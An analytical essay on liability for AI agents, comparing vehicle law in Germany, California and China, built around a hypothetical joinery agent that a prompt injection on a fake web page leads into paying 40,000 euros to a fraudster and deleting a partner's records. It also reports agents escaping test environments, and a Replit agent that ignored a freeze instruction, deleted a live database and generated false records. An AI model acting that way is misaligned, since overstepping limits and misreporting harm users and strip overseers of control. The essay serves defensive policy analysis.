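Companies that test driverless cars have some of the strictest duties of anyone on the road. In California and Shenzhen, a company needs approval and proof of funds before it tests on public streets, and it is responsible for the trial. Legislators assumed that a system still being tested was more likely to fail.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts the companies' agent tests outside the Act. If they are right, agents face fewer rules during testing, when they are least proven, than after release.

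The exemption is sensible because a test in a sealed computer environment is like a drive on a private track, for which nobody expects a carmaker to get a road permit. Researchers also need to find out what a model does when it misbehaves, which would be very hard if every experiment had to meet the standard for a finished product.

But these agents did not stay inside their simulations. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The companies can reply that they had designed simulations and never meant to test in the real world. The Commission can answer that the exemption depends on where the agents actually were. On the companies' reading, the Act would, oddly, cover a developer that planned a careful trial on the internet but not one that let its agents out by mistake.

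The argument is also weaker for a model already on sale. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, nine months before it submitted the false tip, so it is hard to call that a pre-market test.

The Commission does not seem to think it has to stay out. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

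The victims would still have a claim even if the AI Act did not apply at all. The Act regulates what companies may do and how authorities can punish them, while compensation for carelessness comes from national law. The product liability directive also has a gap. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and "putting into service" means a first commercial use in the EU. The directive therefore may not cover an agent that escapes from a test in California and wipes a Berlin student's files, although it would cover the same agent after its release. Under German law, the keeper of a test car is strictly liable from the car's first day on the road.

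### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The case for holding the developer liable is that it can correct a fault for every deployer at once. Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 2,000 deployers 500 euros a year in claims, or 1 million euros in total. The developer could fix the flaw for 300,000 euros, while a deployer can only add a filter around the model for 400 euros. If the deployers pay for the harm, each will add a filter, and together they will spend 800,000 euros, which is 500,000 more than the developer's fix. They could instead contribute 150 euros each towards that fix, but each would rather let the others pay.

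The developer also knows most about the model. It has its internal test results and learns of failures at many deployers, while a single deployer may see one odd error a year. The developer can usually afford to pay, unlike many start-ups.

However, the developer does not know what each deployer will do with the model. A model that is safe enough to draft emails may not be safe enough to send them from a hospital's account. If the developer had to pay for harm from every use, it would have to forbid the risky uses or charge careful deployers for the mistakes of careless ones. The developer of an open model would be in a worse position still, because it cannot correct or withdraw copies that others have downloaded. This is a good objection to making the developer pay for everything, but it is much less convincing when the same fault appears at hundreds of deployers who all used the model as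 its documentation recommended.

The deployer decides what the agent can do. If the product had capped commitments at 500 francs, Heyneman's agent could not have offered 24,000, and such a cap costs almost nothing to add. The deployer can also monitor the agent and switch it off. A stranger harmed by the agent can often identify the deployer from the email or the order, but may never learn whose model it used. These are the reasons for making the keeper of a car pay first, and they apply almost unchanged to a commercial deployer.

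The deployer's best reply is that it cannot inspect the model it rents. It did not see the model's training, and a new version may behave differently in situations the deployer has already tested. A bus company in Germany at least gets a vehicle that a federal authority has approved. No authority gives a deployer that assurance, so it may pay for faults it could not have found. It can choose a different developer or buy insurance, but to do either sensibly it needs reliable information about how often each model fails.

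Under the EU directive, the injured person can avoid this argument by claiming from both companies and leaving them to divide the cost. Their shares may not reflect who was at fault, though, because the ban on limiting liability by contract protects only the injured person. Developers' terms for business customers have commonly limited claims to about a year's fees. A start-up that has paid 6,000 euros in fees and then 100,000 euros to a victim might recover only 6,000 from the developer, even if the model caused all the harm.

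## What the vehicle rules depend on, tested on one agent's mistake

A joinery with twelve employees buys oak from a sawmill and shares a folder of order records with a firm of kitchen fitters. The joinery rents a software agent for purchasing from a start-up, which built the agent on a large developer's model. The agent can browse the web, read the joinery's files, pay from its bank account and edit the shared folder.

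The joinery's owner tells the agent to pay the sawmill's latest invoice and clear out old orders. While checking the sawmill's bank details, the agent opens a page that imitates the sawmill's website. The page shows a different account number and instructions for customers to delete their records of earlier orders. The agent pays 40,000 euros to a sham company, which empties the account within the hour, and deletes the kitchen fitters' records. The fitters spend 15,000 euros recreating them and lose a 10,000-euro job in the meantime.

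Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an agent follows text as an instruction when it should have treated it as information. Both firms have a claim against whoever made the page, but nobody can find that person. The joinery has lost 40,000 euros and still owes the sawmill, and the fitters have lost 25,000 euros because of an agent they never chose to use.

### The same mistake under four sets of rules

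In Shenzhen, the driver of a Level 3 car pays the injured person, while the owner and manager pay for a car that drives itself. If the joinery's owner had been checking every step, she would be the closest equivalent to a driver and would owe the fitters 25,000 euros herself. She wasn't, so the agent's owner and manager owe the money. The joinery is clearly the manager, but the agent's owner could be the start-up, which only rents it out, and the rule does not say how to divide the sum between them. Whoever pays can recover the money from the manufacturer or seller by proving a defect. It is unsettled whether an agent is defective because it followed instructions on a web page, since developers have known about prompt injection for years and have not eliminated it.

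Under German law, the joinery would be the agent's keeper, because it runs the agent at its own expense and controls its use. A keeper must pay even if it did nothing wrong, and the fitters could claim directly from its insurer. But this strict liability covers only death, injury and damage to things. A German appeal court held in 1995 that wiping a disk damages its owner's property, but the fitters kept their records on a server owned by a cloud company. A technical supervisor could have refused to approve the payment, but only if the agent had flagged it first.

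In California, the police would have nobody to send a notice of noncompliance to, because no company holds a permit for a purchasing agent. To get damages, the fitters would have to prove carelessness or a defect. Their best argument is probably that the joinery let an agent delete someone else's files.

Suppose a rule like China's draft Article 97, as summarised in the unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, covered the unlawful deletion of data. The maker could hardly prove that the agent was unrelated to the deletion, because the agent issued the delete command. The maker would face the penalty even if the joinery had ignored advice to protect the folder. The fitters would receive nothing under this rule, because Article 97 concerns punishment. If a legislature extended the reversed burden of proof to compensation, the fitters would have a strong claim, once someone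 had settled whether the "maker" is the start-up or the developer.

| Rules | Who pays the fitters' 25,000 euros | Who can recover afterwards | What the rule leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | The joinery, perhaps with the start-up | Whoever paid, by proving a defect | Who owns a rented agent |
| Germany | The joinery's insurer, if deleted records count as property | The insurer, if it can show that another company was liable | Whether they do count |
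| California | The joinery or the start-up, if the fitters prove carelessness or a defect | Whoever paid, from others at fault | Who would receive the notice |
| China's draft | Nobody, because the rule covers only punishment | Nobody under this rule | Which company is the maker |

None of the four rules makes anyone else cover the joinery's loss of 40,000 euros. They mainly protect people outside the car, and a keeper whose car drives into a wall needs separate insurance for the damage to it. The joinery can claim from the start-up under their contract, which probably limits the claim to a small sum. It may recover more from its bank. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer. The bank may have to refund the money if it skipped this check, but probably not if it issued a warning that the agent ignored.

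### Number plates

The fitters know whose agent deleted their files because it used the joinery's login, which appears in the folder's history. A shop that receives a false order from an unknown agent has no such clue. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update on technical safeguards, says investigators need to find out both which system acted and on whose authority, and describes identity schemes for agents as early-stage.

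An identifier has to distinguish one agent from thousands of identical ones. A model's name only narrows the search, as a car's make and colour would. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such attributes partial identifiers and proposes giving each agent a unique cryptographic identifier. A number plate also leads to someone who can pay. The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, whom *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, describe two ways to make this possible for agents: tie each agent to a legally responsible human, or make the agent a legal person with its own assets. The first is much simpler for the fitters, since a joinery already has an address and a bank account.

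China has gone furthest towards a national scheme. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity layer there that reveals who is behind an agent only to a lawfully authorised authority, never to the businesses that deal with the agent. It works like a number plate, which anyone can read but only some people can trace. This layer protects privacy, but a victim would need an authority's help even to find out whom to contact.

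Elsewhere the gaps are larger. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no federal law on AI identity in the United States, and no technical standard that covers every stage at which one party delegates a task to another. It also finds that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. This is true of dedicated frameworks, but California's ban on the autonomy defence and the EU's product liability rules already address part of the liability question.

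Agents could therefore be required to carry an identifier, like a car's number plate, but enforcement would be harder than on the road, where police can see that a plate is missing. A website often cannot tell an unregistered agent from a person using a browser. The rule would work best for payments, because a bank can refuse one from an agent that does not identify itself, but a bank could not have protected the fitters' folder.

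### Operating limits

A car's operating limits specify conditions such as road type and weather, and its sensors can usually detect whether it is raining. Article 96 of China's draft would require manufacturers to prevent anyone from activating the driving function outside those limits. A software agent's surroundings are whatever text it reads, and it has no sensor to detect when that text is false.

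Its permissions are easier to fix. A simple version is the "rule of two", which Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, include among the best practices that an insurer should ask about. Under this rule, an agent may do at most two of the following:

- process input from untrusted sources
- access data that is not public
- communicate externally or make important internal changes.

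The joinery's agent read a stranger's web page and private order files, then sent money and deleted records. Without access to the files, it could not have matched the invoice to the order. Without access to the web, it could have paid known suppliers but not found new ones. If it had been unable to pay or delete, it could have prepared the payment for the owner to release, but that would have given the work back to a busy person who might approve it without looking.

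Splitting the work between two agents, one that reads the web and one that pays, would not stop the joinery's money from going to the wrong supplier if the first agent passed the false account number to the second. The paying agent must accept only accounts from a list that somebody has checked, preferably by ringing the number on an old invoice. Accounts departments have long used the same check to protect human clerks from fraud.

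So agents can meet this condition for the actions they can take, but not for the situations in which they take them. A robotaxi's operator, by contrast, can keep it off an unfamiliar street. This difference is serious, but it matters less if the worst thing the agent can do is easy to fix.

### Stopping halfway

A car that reaches a minimal risk condition stands still, which usually reduces the danger, but an agent that stops does not undo what it has already done.

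Suppose the joinery's agent is switching suppliers. It cancels the old order for oak, pays a deposit to a new sawmill and then places the new order. If the owner stops it after the first step, she has no oak on the way. If she stops it after the second, she has also paid a deposit on oak she hasn't ordered. Letting the agent finish might have been the safest choice, even if she was right to be suspicious. As for the 40,000 euros, an instant transfer in the euro area arrives within ten seconds, so stopping the agent afterwards would not retrieve the money.

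Database engineers solved a version of this problem decades ago with transactions, in which either every step takes effect or none does. That works when one system controls all the steps. But the bank, the sawmill and the cloud company will not undo their steps if another one fails, so the agent can only take new steps to offset the old ones, such as asking for a refund, and those can fail too.

An instruction to stop may also have no effect. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from Replit, a software company, that deleted a live database after a user had told it to freeze all changes, and then generated about 4,000 false records. A dependable off switch has to work even if the model doesn't follow instructions, for instance by cancelling its passwords. This resembles the German requirement that a supervisor be able to switch the car off, but it can only prevent further actions by the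 agent.

Agents can meet this condition for tasks whose steps are reversible, but not in general. A law that only required agents to stop when in doubt would cause some of the harm described above. A more useful law would require the company that builds the agent to put irreversible steps last and delay them where possible. If the shared folder had kept deleted files for 30 days, the fitters would have lost perhaps an hour. A one-day wait before the first payment to any new account might have saved the 40,000 euros.

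### The log

The false page will probably be gone by the time anyone investigates, so a useful log must contain the page as the agent received it, the owner's instruction, the permissions in force, the model version and every command. The saved page serves the same purpose as a car's camera images, which Germany's list of required data omits.

With such a log, an expert can start to divide the responsibility. If other models ignore the same page, the developer needs to explain why its own model didn't. If the start-up had switched off a filter for suspicious instructions, the start-up is more likely to be at fault. If the joinery gave the agent permission to delete files after the start-up had advised against it, the joinery has a weak case. Trout and colleagues think that without the log, it is often impossible to tell a model's error from another company's configuration mistake.

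Agents could meet this condition more easily than cars did, because their actions are already digital and text takes up much less space than video. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a record of the whole chain of actions as a basic control, and notes that AIUC-1, a private standard for agents, requires one. But the standard binds only the companies that adopt it. The start-up would also hold the evidence against itself, like a carmaker after a crash. The log would contain the joinery's prices and details of the fitters' customers, so a court would have to limit who could read it.

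### Who is the responsible company?

A legislator can make a single company responsible by naming it. Shanghai does this by requiring a driverless vehicle's operator to pay first (CleanTechnica, 2025). An equivalent rule for agents could name the start-up, because it runs the service. The fitters would then have one company to claim from, and it could not send them to the developer.

The argument against naming only one responsible party is that neither the developer nor the user has complete control. *Governing AI Agents* cites the view that they should share liability for this reason. It also suggests that the law could hold a specialised agent to a higher standard than a general one in the same field. A purchasing agent would then be expected to be as careful about changed bank details as an experienced buyer. But large developers might then avoid specialised products, leaving them to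 poorer companies that build less reliable agents.

Suppose instead that an apprentice at the joinery downloads an open-weight model, one whose numerical values anyone can copy and run, and builds the agent with it. No start-up is involved, and the model's developer has no control over the apprentice's copy. The developer may also have published the model free of charge, and the EU's product liability rules exclude free software supplied outside a commercial activity.

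The German rule works well for open models because the joinery is still the keeper, whoever made the agent. China's draft rule works badly because the maker would have to prove it was not at fault without access to the log, and a foreign maker might have no importer. California's notice would have no recipient. Rules that first hold the person running the agent responsible are therefore safer for open models than rules that start with the manufacturer. They fail only if that person is anonymous or has no money.

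A mistake is harder to deal with when it involves several agents from different firms. Say the joinery's agent asks another company's agent for the sawmill's bank details, and that agent gets them from a third company's page reader. The page reader returns the false number without the page, so the joinery's agent never receives the text that caused the mistake. A second agent is also a weaker check than it seems. In a study that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents that had encountered the same scam agreed with each other instead of verifying it independently.

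Each of the three companies can blame the other two. If each keeps a usable log nine times out of ten, and the failures are independent, all three logs will be usable only 73 percent of the time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that the companies assign accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

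The law on motorway pile-ups gives outsiders a stronger remedy. In Germany, an injured passer-by can claim from the keeper of any car that contributed to the harm, and the keepers then divide the cost according to how much of the harm each car caused. Under the same rule, the fitters could claim from the joinery, and the three companies in the chain would have to settle their shares among themselves. The rule works without a single responsible company, but each agent must have a traceable keeper with money or insurance.

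*The Agent Economy* (2026) considers another way to supply the money, by having agents post cryptocurrency as collateral. That might help if the keeper is anonymous. But a deposit of 5,000 euros would cover only a fifth of the fitters' loss, and a deposit large enough for rare disasters would lock up a lot of money. The paper recommends that the person behind the agent be liable at first, with insurance and collateral gradually taking over.

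### Why losing money is different

The vehicle rules are written for accidents that injure someone or damage property. Courts are much more reluctant to compensate a purely financial loss, meaning one that does not result from injury or damage to the claimant's property.

One reason is that financial losses spread widely. A lorry that hits a bridge may injure one person and make 10,000 others late, some of whom miss flights or lose contracts. If the lorry's keeper had to compensate them all, no insurer could predict the bill. Another reason is that one firm's loss is often another's gain. If the fitters lose a job, a competitor gets it, so society loses less than they do. Businesses also lawfully take customers from one another every day, and the law cannot treat every such loss as a wrong. Finally, companies that deal with each other can agree in advance who bears which risk.

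German law follows this reasoning closely. Its general rule on negligence protects life, health, property and similar rights, but not wealth as such. California has some exceptions, such as when the parties have a special relationship. But in 2019 its supreme court refused to let local businesses recover lost income after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove away their customers.

These reasons apply unevenly to the joinery's case. The fitters are one identifiable firm, and the deletion was bound to hurt them. The 40,000 euros went to a thief, whose gain nobody would count as a benefit to society. The last reason is a better one for caution, because the fitters and the joinery work together and could have agreed on backups and on who pays for lost files. Their contract may also give the fitters a claim that the general law does not. A stranger whose records the agent deleted would have no such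 contract.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions unjust enrichment as another legal basis for claims against companies that profit from agents. Under it, a court can take away profits that a company made unfairly at others' expense. This might discourage a large provider from selling an unsafe product, but it would do little for the fitters if the start-up earned only 50 euros a month from the joinery.

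Agents do not meet this condition, and better engineering cannot change that, because people use them to handle money and data. A legislator would have to decide to cover some of these losses. Deleted and corrupted data would be a sensible place to start, since the victims are usually identifiable and a court can measure the loss by the cost of restoring the data. Strict liability for every disappointed buyer or missed opportunity would be much harder to insure.

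### Insurance without stable mileage

A car insurer can look up how often similar cars crash and how much the injuries cost. Trout and colleagues propose a formula for agents that starts from the same ingredients. In simplified form,

premium = cost of an incident × chance per action × number of actions ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The full version also adjusts for the system's safeguards, the business sector and the risk of many claims at once. Suppose the joinery's agent takes 2,500 risky actions a year, a serious mistake costs 40,000 euros, and the insurer wants a margin of 20 percent of the premium. If one action in 50,000 leads to a serious mistake, the premium is 2,500 euros. At one in 500,000 it is 250 euros, and at one in 5,000 it is 25,000. The joinery would pay 250 euros but would stop using the agent at 25,000, so the insurer has to know the rate fairly well.

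Agents with many customers build up this kind of record quickly. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of serious mistakes is below one in 50,000 actions, the start-up needs about 150,000 actions without one. The joinery alone would take 60 years to produce that many, but 1,000 similar customers would take about three weeks.

An agent's track record goes out of date. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, and a thief can design a web page that tricks an agent with a perfect record, whereas cyclists don't change their behavior to deceive cars. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, customers may be giving the agent tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy, when the insurer reviews the price.

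They also estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, while the worst incidents became more expensive, but they warn that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions. Because three developers supply the models for over 80 percent of deployments, one flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once. Trout works for a company that insures agents and maintains the AIUC-1 standard, which is a reason for caution about the paper's optimism on future insurance cover. The difficulties the paper lists are credible partly because they are inconvenient for that company.

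American insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or finished work. According to Trout and colleagues, state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusions insurers have filed.

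These exclusions would change less for an American joinery than the headlines suggest, because a standard general liability policy already does not cover the policyholder's own stolen money or count electronic data as tangible property. The joinery would need cyber, crime or professional liability cover, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through policies for professional errors too. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that helps insurers assess AI risk, says that most companies have not bought special AI policies, though many have lost their AI cover.

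Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the insurance broker Marsh, gives a good reason to be wary of broad exclusions. He argues that some AI risks are developments of old ones, and that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. The joinery's case fits this argument, because a false invoice could have fooled a human bookkeeper into making the same payment. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, as saying there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so they have a reason to prefer fewer exclusions, but insurers are clearly acting on very little experience of losses.

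Specialists have started to sell the missing cover. Armilla AI (2026) offers up to 25 million dollars per organisation, including for autonomous agents, and Trout and colleagues have found policies with limits of up to 50 million. *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* (Araullo, 2026) reports that Armilla and the insurer Chaucer also sell a combined product, with fixed rules for losses that mix a cyber incident, a technology failure and an AI error. That would suit the joinery's mixture of fraud and software failure. Harbor, a start-up that raised 10 million dollars in October, wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (*AI exclusions are spreading*, Insurance Business, 2026).

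Compulsory car insurance protects the victim, and a German insurer generally has to pay her even if its customer broke the terms. An agent policy is voluntary, protects the company that buys it, and may have wide gaps. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that begin with a failure in the developer's model, because one flaw could bankrupt the insurer. The joinery's insurer could then refuse to pay by arguing that the model failed when it followed the page. This exclusion may be the only way to sell affordable cover at present, but it removes cover in one of the cases where outsiders most need it.

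### Sandboxes

Driverless cars built their record under trial permits. The nearest equivalent for agents is a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test a product under an authority's supervision. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox by August 2026.

Like the vehicle rules, the Act separates compensation from punishment. A company in a sandbox remains liable for damage to outsiders, but the authorities will not fine it if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. For purchasing agents, a plan might admit 20 firms, limit each payment to 500 euros, and allow deletions only in folders with a backup. The authority could plant false pages to see how many agents follow them and raise the limits as results improve, much as Shenzhen's draft moves fleets to harder roads.

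Agents could meet such conditions quite easily, and the results would give insurers figures they lack. But a company can sell an ordinary purchasing agent without joining a sandbox. Companies that test driverless cars in California or Shenzhen must take part in trials, so the results there provide some information about every company on the road. A voluntary sandbox will mostly attract careful companies, so its results may make agents in general look safer than they are.

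### Does the comparison mislead?

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the main reason to distrust the comparison. Self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners work within fixed constraints and do not negotiate independently with other machines. An agent built on a language model can produce any sentence, so nobody can list everything it might do. A regulator who thinks of agents as cars may overestimate how much can be learned from a test route or a mileage figure.

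In *Relational Archetypes*, Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) defend the comparison and want to extend it. They point out that a self-driving vehicle is technically a kind of agent, and that cars already must coordinate and compete with strangers in traffic. They criticise earlier work for concentrating on levels of autonomy. The same car can assist its passenger and compete with a taxi driver, and an agent can help one person at another's expense. The joinery's agent, for example, harmed the fitters while working for the joinery.

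Lorente and colleagues also note that engineers have made driverless cars cautious because they cannot anticipate everything people do, and suggest that designers of agents could learn from this. A cautious purchasing agent would refuse any changed account number until somebody had checked it. The San Francisco blackout shows the drawback of this approach if thousands of machines all wait for people at once.

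Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) offer a more modest defence in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They argue that without some grading of autonomy like the one for cars, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. This is true, but the joinery's agent would have been much less dangerous at the same level of autonomy if it had been unable to pay new accounts.

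The critics have the better argument about permits and operating limits, which depend on knowing roughly what a machine will encounter and do, but their argument is weaker against the keeper's duty to pay. German law also makes people who keep pet dogs strictly liable for the harm the dogs do, even though nobody can list everything a dog might do. Unpredictability is, if anything, a reason for strict liability, because the victim of an unpredictable machine will find it especially hard to prove that someone was careless.
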